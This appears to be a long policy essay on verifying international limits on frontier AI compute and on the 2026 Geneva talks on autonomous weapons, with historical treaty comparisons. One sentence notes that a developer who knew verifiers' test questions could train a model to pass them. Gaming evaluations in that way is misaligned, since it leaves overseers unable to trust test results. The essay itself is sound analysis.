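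The main gap is the chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the remainder belong to small known owners and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for about 125 training runs of the size in the example. Many chips with known owners also have no known location. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which was never meant to be complete, accounts for 15 percent of the chips.

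A registry exposes commercial information, such as who buys how many chips, and the location of computing that armed forces may depend on. Companies could probably accept that, but defence ministries would find it harder.

### Inspection of data centres

Inspectors who visit a declared site can count the chips, compare them with the registry, install tamper-evident cameras and look for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected civilian nuclear plants in a similar way for decades, so the method is ready in practice. It works best when the rule requires the chips to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that makes the whole system reliable, since inspectors can confirm that a facility has no power without understanding its software.

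In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a system built on this kind of access. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. It would also limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which 16 chips would take about five years to reach by the arithmetic above. They set this limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce dangerous capabilities. Satellites can't find clusters of a few dozen chips, so the draft also relies on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers to locate them. These rules would probably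 cover many ordinary companies and universities.

Some treaties allow inspections of undeclared sites at short notice, but someone has to know where to send the inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore count these inspections as a supplement to other methods. A person who walks through a running data centre can also learn a good deal about its layout and security but very little about what it is computing.

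### Checks on a declared training run

A developer can save copies of a model at intervals during training, together with the data and code. A verifier can then rerun random segments of the training on chips it trusts and see whether roughly the same model comes out. A match is evidence that the declared run produced the declared model, but this check doesn't cover other runs in the same building.

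To cover those, Baker and colleagues would add power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total computing. If the declared work explains nearly all of it, the chips can have done little else. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 8 percent could hide the 8,000 chips in the example. Researchers also lack complete tests for telling a genuine training record from a fabricated one, and someone would have to build secure facilities for the reruns. These checks also involve the developer's most valuable secrets, since the verifier's chips need the model, its training data and its code.

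### Hardware that reports on itself

AI chips could also keep their own records. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Confidential computing, a related feature of Nvidia's recent chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data and both get the result without seeing each other's data.

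Security features built into the chip could in principle give the clearest view, because every other method observes the chip from outside. But their security record is mixed, and researchers with small budgets have broken several of them. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, so fixing one could mean replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can confirm the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A Chinese verifier would therefore have to trust a chip designed by an American company, or an American verifier a chip designed by Huawei.

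Separate devices attached to the network cables or power supply avoid part of this problem. They can be simple and made in older factories, and both governments can take samples apart. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and deploy them in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the most informative network devices would require redesigning equipment right next to the AI chips, and precise checking might take millions of sensors, one for every chip. The two estimates are closer than they look, since Harack and colleagues still allow a few years for a full system.

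In a small trial, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. The trial also had willing participants, which a treaty can't count on.

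### Why use is harder to check than training

Inference, or running a trained model, takes far less hardware than training one. A server with eight H100s can run many large models and draws about 11 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power in the example, so satellites will not find it. A company that serves millions of customers needs a large data centre, and Baker and colleagues designed their methods for such mass deployment. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous on a much smaller scale, and think only the on-chip features and the network devices might help there.

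Violations of a rule on use are also harder to recognise than violations of a training cap, which consist of using too much computing. The same model on the same chips may be writing a contract or looking for a weakness in a power grid, and inspectors can tell which only from the users' requests and the model's answers. Checking such a rule means running tests on what people typed, so it affects every customer's privacy as well as the developer's secrets. Power measurements may distinguish training from inference, but they are too coarse to separate permitted inference from forbidden inference.

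In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort. But they rated verification for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after the same effort.

Research is even harder to check. People can think of a better algorithm without a large building or much electricity, so inspectors would have to watch people. MIRI's draft restricts some research on algorithms, because better algorithms would undermine its cap on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but leaves open which research it should cover.

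### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Training a frontier model takes a large staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the people who built or maintained the data centres. Any of these people could report a violation, and a treaty could protect and pay those who did. Inspectors could also interview staff. Both measures could start quickly, and unlike a power meter, an employee can explain what a project was for.

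But silence from insiders may mean either that nobody is breaking the rules or that those who know are loyal or afraid. Legal protection would help whistleblowers less in a state that imprisons people for revealing secrets, so this method would probably be more informative about American companies than about Chinese ones. Companies may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues nevertheless count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six "layers", each of which could in principle verify a treaty alone. (The other three are the on-chip features, the network devices and the sensors.) Harack and colleagues think methods that depend on people are too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. That seems the safer assumption when one large undetected violation could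 matter a great deal.

Governments will spy on each other's AI programmes with or without a treaty. Intelligence can reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden site, without the other side's consent. But a government often can't show its evidence without exposing the source, so other parties have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations. That would work if one of the two cheated, but not if both preferred to overlook a violation.

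### The dilemma of transparency and security

In nuclear arms control, too, governments have often wanted restraint but refused inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure the other side that it is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information against it. If no level of monitoring does both, the two states keep arming, even when a deal would leave both better off.

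For the location of data centres the dilemma is moderate. A register of chips could serve as a list of targets, and an army that depends on AI will not want to hand one over. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues note that a state loses nothing from inspection if its rival already has the information. Declaring the largest data centres reveals little, because they are visible from orbit. A declaration would tell the verifier most about the small ones, which satellites can't find and whose secrecy is still valuable.

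The problem is worse for model weights, the trained parameters, than for missiles, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The developer's training methods are nearly as sensitive. A Chinese company that publishes its weights would have less to lose from inspection than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep theirs secret, though both sides would want to protect their methods and data.

Software can report "pass" or "fail" and nothing else, whereas nuclear inspections have relied on people, who, as Harack observes, can't forget what they have seen. In his proposed system, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments while the developer's chips run. These are short strings that identify a piece of data without revealing it. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that the two governments have built and guard together. The strings prove that it is the same data,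 and a program tests it there. The verifier can also keep its tests secret, which matters because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them.

This moves the problem to the hardware. Each government would have to believe that the other side had planted nothing in the devices or the neutral data centre, and it could learn that only by inspecting them closely. Purpose-built devices are easier to open up than a rival's best AI chips, so the dilemma becomes smaller but doesn't disappear. No two rival powers have yet tried the system.

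Compliance is hardest to check when military work is involved. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a difficulty with any technology that has both civilian and military uses, which is that states may want to limit the military uses but keep the civilian ones. If the same data centre serves a bank and an air force, an inspector who looks for one kind of work may learn about the other. MIRI's draft lists the leak of sensitive information among its own drawbacks.

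How much inspection a state demands also depends on what it fears. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. Discussing the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with senators in 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". A government that expected a small lead in AI to decide a war would accept less doubt about compliance than he did, while one that saw AI mainly as an industry could accept more.

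In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, after a change of leader or during unrest, can make arms control possible, and that states that expect deception then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

The United States and the Soviet Union had an early version of this argument in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system of control was working.

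Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban's entry into force, then work out the controls. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

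Each plan's order of steps favoured the side that proposed it, so either government could have refused the other's plan in good faith. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have surveyed Soviet industry while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme before it had built a bomb. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no means of knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

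A treaty on frontier AI could run into the same trouble. If Washington asked for inspections before any limits, China would have to open its data centres while still behind. A Chinese proposal to ban certain models first and discuss inspection later would require the United States to give up its lead without being able to check China's compliance. The parallel is weaker in one respect, because both countries already have frontier developers, whereas in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. That makes it easier to trade small steps, such as declaring the largest data centres at the same time and capping the largest training runs once each side has checked the other's list. MIRI's draft also comes with a plan for introducing it in stages. Small steps postpone the question of who has to expose the most sensitive sites until the two governments have some experience of each other's inspectors.

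### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have said

The best-known American statement that combines AI and verification is about biological weapons. On 23 September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to check compliance with the convention, and the proposal didn't commit anyone to inspections of AI. Trump hoped that the UN would play a constructive role, but didn't explain what data the system would use or who would run it.

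Such a system might help analysts search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. It would still need information from inside laboratories, which governments have been reluctant to give. Other states would also have to trust whoever trained the model, so Russia and China would face much the same question about an American system as about an American chip.

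The United States rejects global regulation of AI and would presumably also reject an international inspectorate, though this is an inference from general remarks. It does not object in principle to verification. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, issued under the previous administration, made mutually verifiable nuclear arms control a goal, provided that other states reciprocated.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for a system to test and assess AI according to its level of risk, which could be done entirely under national control. Xi's insistence on human control likewise leaves open who would check it. China and Russia have both called for a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, though negotiations on one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. So neither opposes international inspection as such, at least for biology.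 But Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following February.

In their public statements on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, the three governments argued mostly about whether to have common rules and who should write them. Claims about which inspections they would accept come from analysts. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist disclosing where their chips are, and Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts the same. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They observe that lawmakers in Washington and officials in Beijing have retreated from stricter rules for fear of falling behind, and suggest that reliable verification would ease that fear. It might do so for a government that wanted limits and feared only being cheated. Better inspection would remove an excuse for a government that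 wants to stay ahead, as Trump says he does, but it wouldn't give that government a reason to agree.

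## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons have the most developed text of any AI subject that governments are still negotiating. According to a United Nations transcript, an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair later presented it to the parties. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument". Governments have produced nothing comparable on limits for frontier AI, where all the detailed drafts come from outside government.

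Autonomous weapons are also easier to write rules for. The law of armed conflict already regulates how armies use weapons, so the drafters can start from accepted duties, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians. They don't need a compute threshold, because a small model on a cheap drone can pick a target. And many states can build such weapons, so a treaty would restrain some armies even if the largest powers stayed out. Verification is no easier, though, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving each strike, and the difference may be a software setting that an inspector can't see from outside. The drafts mostly leave each state to check its own weapons.

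### From expert meetings to a rolling text

The CCW's parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked for an informal meeting of experts. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the Fifth Review Conference then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons for legality. The principles were easy to accept because they don't bind anyone or forbid any particular weapon.

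The Sixth Review Conference failed to agree on rules in December 2021. Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* attributes this to opposition, particularly from Russia and the United States. The parties did extend the experts' mandate and told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations conference document (2022).

In November 2023 the parties moved a little closer to a treaty. Their new mandate called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls "a carefully crafted formula". This allowed states that wanted a treaty and states that wanted voluntary guidelines to work on the same paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban, argued at the time in its *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that the caveats were there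 to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations".

The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, turned the elements into a rolling text. He divided it into boxes, one for each part of a possible instrument, and revised them as delegates argued. In one week in September 2025, he rewrote the first box in time for a debate on Thursday, and on Friday the delegates discussed wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the weapons' critical functions, as Varella recounts in *Make It or Break It* (2025). He also held online consultations between sessions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes one in January 2026, at which the chair explained his latest changes to observers.

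By November 2025, 44 states had backed a joint statement in favour of negotiating on this text, according to a working paper filed with the United Nations (2025). The parties' annual meeting that month lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The parties skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### What the text would prohibit and restrict

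The chair's drafts of 2025 divided autonomous weapons into two tiers. The drafts would prohibit any system that an army can't use lawfully, for example because nobody can direct its attacks at a military target or limit their effects. For all other systems, armed forces would have to limit the types of target, where and for how long a weapon operates, and the scale of the attack. States would also have to review the weapons, train the people who use them and keep someone accountable for the results.

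The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" recurred in the talks, and the disputed word was "control". The US Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could arguably satisfy by thinking carefully before launch. "Control" suggests that somebody can still intervene after launch, which is harder to promise when the enemy is jamming a drone's radio link.

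A ban on weapons that can't comply with existing law forbids only what is already illegal. It would mainly help states agree on which weapons those are. The ICRC wants a broader ban that covers unpredictable systems and all systems that directly target people, according to A News. China has asked for a much narrower one. In 2018 it described the unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and teaches itself beyond what humans expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five properties, so a ban based on that definition would restrict China very little.

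Several details of the 2026 negotiations come from Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Løvold writes that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened widely supported provisions at the September session. He cites a person familiar with the talks who described this to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch also favours a treaty, but its *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found "some positive elements" in the report.

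The cuts left a text that a later negotiator can usefully treat as a minimum. Washington and Moscow could have blocked the report and didn't, so both have accepted what remains as elements, though not as law. That minimum is not firm, because Türkiye said shortly before the report's adoption that it would join the consensus only on a "clear understanding" about the set of elements, according to a United Nations transcript. Other governments may have had similar unstated reservations.

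### What states wanted in the autumn of 2026

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) made the most ambitious formal proposal in October. They wanted three negotiating sessions totalling 25 days in 2027, and a draft protocol by the parties' annual meeting that year. They left the content to the negotiators, who would build on the September elements.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the Seventh Review Conference, proposed a slower version on 23 October. It kept the words "draft protocol" but allowed 15 days of negotiation a year in 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, still wanted one year. It said states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as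 a waste of resources.

The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text. This matched the preference it and Russia had already stated for open-ended discussions over negotiations and voluntary guidelines over a protocol. Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. Only France and Germany had signed the 2025 paper in favour of negotiating, and none of the three joined the seven sponsors.

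On 29 October the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, but China did not.

Both sides have used the vote and several other counts as measures of support, but they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
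|---|---|
| 163 | UN members that voted for the October resolution, whether or not they belong to the CCW |
| 130 | Countries that have signalled support for a new treaty in any forum, as cited by Løvold |
| 128 | Parties to the CCW, each of which can block a decision |
| About 100 | States that backed binding rules at the November conference, according to Reuters |
| 98 | States that campaigners counted as supportive or open |
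| 76 | States that had called for a move to negotiations by September, 70 of them CCW parties |

The 163 votes for the resolution are the largest of these figures but the least informative. The number exceeds the CCW's membership, so at least 35 of those states have no say in its decisions. The resolution also asked for negotiations on "an instrument", and a government could vote for that while preferring voluntary guidelines. The campaigners' count of 98 includes states that were merely open to the idea. The count of 70 parties, which Human Rights Watch took from Stop Killer Robots, is a better measure of firm support within the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the CCW decides by consensus.

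### The dispute over observers

Russia nearly stopped the conference from discussing weapons at all. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia had objected to observers before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally in November 2024 because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if they restricted observers.

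On 12 and 13 November 2026, Russia again held up the agendas, this time at two smaller meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war. It would accept them only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and Germany argued that it would overturn the powers of the conference president. The United States also objected, so it was not working with Russia on everything. Both meetings ended without an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

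When the Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well. Delegates worked on the autonomous weapons text behind closed doors for much of the week. They never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing convention, which is part of a review conference's purpose, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, later said this disappointed her. The dispute over procedure also took time from a five-day conference that has to end in consensus, and such delays help a delegation that wants little to happen.

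### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's two-year plan for a binding protocol, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The wording then changed as follows.

| Time | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
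| Start of the week | "Negotiate" a "protocol" by 2028 | The group succeeds only if it produces a draft treaty |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate", "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" | Both the task and the legal form are in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | The form is binding, but new rules come only "where appropriate" |
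| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty is the default, and opponents have to argue against it |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | There is no default |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The form is open, but the text has to contain limits |
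| About 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The form and the content are both open |

None of these versions would have obliged a state to accept a treaty, but they differed in what the experts would have to produce to fulfil their task. Under the final wording, a list of good practices would be enough.

The loss of "protocol" mattered most, because the word would have settled the legal form before anyone wrote a rule. The "presumption of a protocol" was a clever compromise that let Russia and the United States reserve their position but required them to win the argument against a protocol later. Removing the phrase shifted that burden to supporters of a treaty.

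The next most important loss was the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to a CCW instrument that would impose them, even though the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". Without the phrase, the experts could meet their mandate with a text that only restates existing law.

The verb "negotiate" received the most attention, but it probably mattered less than the noun after it. "Elaborate" can also lead to a treaty if the noun is strong enough. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's own proposal, set up a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. But the CCW's 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", and it produced no rules. "Elaborate" creates less expectation than "negotiate" that states will arrive with instructions to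 make a deal.

The words "by consensus" in the mandate confirmed a veto that every party already had in practice. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". With those words in place, a chair can't easily forward a text over one state's objection.

The order of the concessions looks like a mistake in hindsight. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any "negotiations". If that was true, the majority gave up "protocol" with no chance of getting "negotiate" in return. Delegates might reasonably have thought he was bluffing, since diplomats sometimes get new instructions in the middle of the night.

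Løvold advocates a treaty, but other sources support the main points of this account. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, confirms the final verb, the 2028 date and the lack of any commitment to binding rules. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the objections to "negotiate". LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, relays the Guardian's report that Russia dragged out the talks and that the United States also didn't support binding rules. The exact hours and the intermediate wordings come only from Løvold, who was reporting on closed meetings and marks some of it as hearsay.

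He blames both powers in his headline, but the objections he describes from the last hours are all Russian. The United States may have objected just as firmly and left Russia to raise the objections. It may also have been willing to accept the 2:00 text, which left the legal form open. The published accounts don't show which is true. The answer matters for 2028 because persuading one government is easier than persuading two.

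### The 2027 sessions and the 2028 decision

The expert group resumes work in 2027 and has until 2028 to develop the instrument. It must also recommend a legal form, including whether the text should become a binding protocol. The parties then decide, again by consensus, presumably at their annual meeting late in 2028. That would be close to the US presidential election but before the next president takes office, so the Trump administration will probably still hold the American veto.

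Nakamitsu is hopeful about the result. The possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", she said, and she urged states to start work as early as the following Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times. She also conceded that the result was a "glass half full or half empty", since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The successive mandates give some support for her hope. The experts were to produce "possible measures" under the 2021 mandate and "elements of an instrument" under the 2023 one. They now have to produce the instrument itself. If they do, the parties will have a complete text for the first time, and a state that blocks it will have to say which articles it can't accept.

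Critics expect more delay, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The parties left the legal form open in 2023 and again in 2026. A protocol requires consensus, so the states that oppose binding rules can block one in 2028 without winning a vote. The CCW adopted its last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

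Nakamitsu is describing what the mandate allows, while the critics are predicting how Russia and the United States will use it. Both can be right, but the critics' prediction fits the record better. The United States and Russia object to any binding rules, and another 30 days or so of drafting is unlikely to change that. If either country refuses to let prohibitions back into the text in 2027, even in square brackets, a binding protocol in 2028 is very unlikely.

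The majority also has an unused option inside the convention. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains, any party can propose a protocol in writing. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, he has to convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The convention has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and 70 have already said they favour negotiations.

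In theory, neither Russia nor the United States could stop such a conference from opening. But a government that signs a statement in favour of negotiations may not want to force them on the United States, especially if it is an American ally. The conference would also have to agree on how to make decisions, and Russia would presumably insist on consensus again. Some campaigners would rather move the talks out of the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Either way, the negotiators would probably start from the elements the experts adopted in September.

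## Ways to keep an unfinished treaty text available

The experts on autonomous weapons can keep using their September 2026 elements because the parties to the CCW renewed the group's mandate. Without such a decision, an unfinished text goes into an archive, and a government that wants it back must first persuade the others to meet. Negotiators who run out of time can renew the mandate, put off the hardest part of the text, suspend the session, or take the draft to a forum where no state has a veto. Each of these has at least kept talks going. But governments have kept talks on biological weapons and on nuclear material formally open for decades without getting a treaty.

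### A renewed mandate: chemical weapons

The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that had 39 members in 1992, works by consensus. Its negotiating committees last for one annual session, and any member can block a committee's renewal. If the members renew it, the committee goes back to its draft.

When the chemical weapons talks began in 1980, the members asked a working group only to define the issues that negotiations would have to settle, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, which implements the treaty there. In April 1984 the American vice president, George H. W. Bush, presented a draft treaty with systematic on-site inspections. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, but it became the basis of the rolling text, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*. That year the UN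 Secretary-General also announced that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and the conference gave the group a mandate to negotiate a ban. The mandate excluded final drafting, so governments could work on the articles without accepting that there would be a treaty.

The committee carried the text forward from one year to the next in its reports. One of the last reports had the draft convention in its first appendix and papers on less settled issues in its second. The committee recommended that the Conference on Disarmament use the first appendix "for further negotiation and drafting" and draw on the second as well. A delegation that got a paragraph into the draft one year could therefore expect to find it there the next, and new diplomats could see which words were still in dispute.

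The negotiations took a decade of meetings, and for most of that time the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest owners of chemical weapons, couldn't agree on inspections. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections at short notice. In May 1991 President Bush gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and dropped a plan to keep 2 percent of the American stockpile until every state capable of making such weapons had joined the convention. Negotiators had already drafted most of the articles by then. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) records that the members had re-established the committee in February of that year to work toward the convention's "final elaboration at the earliest date".

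Australia presented a complete model text for the Chemical Weapons Convention in March 1992. The negotiating committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, then wrote a compromise that states had to accept or reject as a whole. China and Pakistan wanted weaker language because they feared intrusive inspections of their chemical industries, and sources told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the two countries might not sign. The General Assembly approved the convention on 30 November 1992, according to *Assembly commends chemical weapons ban, reviews nuclear, security items* (1993), and both countries signed it the following January. It entered into force in 1997, after 65 states had ratified it.

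### A postponed annex: the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) planned to adopt a pandemic treaty in May 2024 but couldn't reach consensus, as Global Policy Forum's *World Health Assembly 2025* (2025) recounts. They kept a draft in which WHO marked text with initial agreement in green and text on which views had begun to converge in yellow. It left text uncoloured where views had not begun to converge, and put competing wordings in brackets. The draft also stated the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a state could still withdraw its agreement to a green paragraph.

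The hardest part of the WHO pandemic agreement to negotiate was pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries that provide samples of a dangerous virus want a guarantee that they will receive the resulting vaccines, while countries with large drug industries worry that compulsory sharing would slow research. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted the agreement and left the details of this system to an annex. WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly to adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the negotiators have tried to get every country to agree.

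Postponing the annex let negotiators settle the other articles and even part of the disputed bargain. Under Article 12 of the published text (WHO, 2025), participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic emergency, including at least 10 percent of production as a donation. The annex has to define which pathogens are covered, what the manufacturers' contracts contain and who controls the data.

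The drawback is that, under Article 31, states can't sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. Sixty of them must then ratify it. A dispute about one article therefore holds up the other 34. The drafters could have opened the main text for signature immediately, as states did with the ozone convention. But wealthy countries would then have had less reason to make concessions on the annex, so the rule protects the states that most want benefit-sharing. The Assembly urged governments to follow the relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurred in the meantime. This is weaker than provisional application because it isn't binding.

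The annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement was due in May 2026, but members extended the deadline by up to a year. South Africa's delegate warned at the time that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex" (The Straits Times, *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty*, 2026). Buder (2026) points out in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the extension explicitly requires legally binding contracts with WHO, which makes it harder to rely on voluntary benefit-sharing. More than 80 states, many of them African, had submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Negotiators who extend a mandate to keep a text available should expect the other side to ask for something in the new wording.

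By July 2026, negotiators were considering two rival designs. The African group wants the countries that supply samples to keep control of the samples and the raw data, while the European Union would link existing laboratories and databases under common rules. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the September round brought some convergence but no consensus, and that some delegations saw no reason to rush. The ninth round ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions before the deadline of May 2027. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on pandemics, estimated in May that the agreement was two to three years from entering into force.

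### A suspended session: plastics

A committee that closes its last planned session without an agreed text may have to go back to its parent body, where states can reopen the mandate. It can instead agree to suspend the session and meet again later under its existing mandate, without the parent body's approval.

The UN Environment Assembly decided in March 2022 that states should negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution within about two years, covering the full life cycle of plastic. The fifth session, which was meant to be the last, opened in Busan, South Korea, in November 2024 and has not closed. Delegates resumed it in Geneva in August 2025, and again for one day in February 2026 to elect officers after the chair resigned, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. The session is due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027.

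Suspending the plastics treaty talks has preserved the committee and its mandate, but not an agreed draft. In Geneva the chair at the time, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, offered a compromise on the second-to-last day. The states that wanted strong rules called it a weak plan for managing waste, and the oil producers said it crossed their red lines (TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil as nations reject draft*). His successor, Julio Cordano of Chile, has spent 2026 holding informal meetings of the heads of delegation, but these meetings can't take decisions. The latest in-person meeting, in Bangkok in September, excluded observers and the press, according to Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026). Such meetings are expensive when they need interpretation into six languages.

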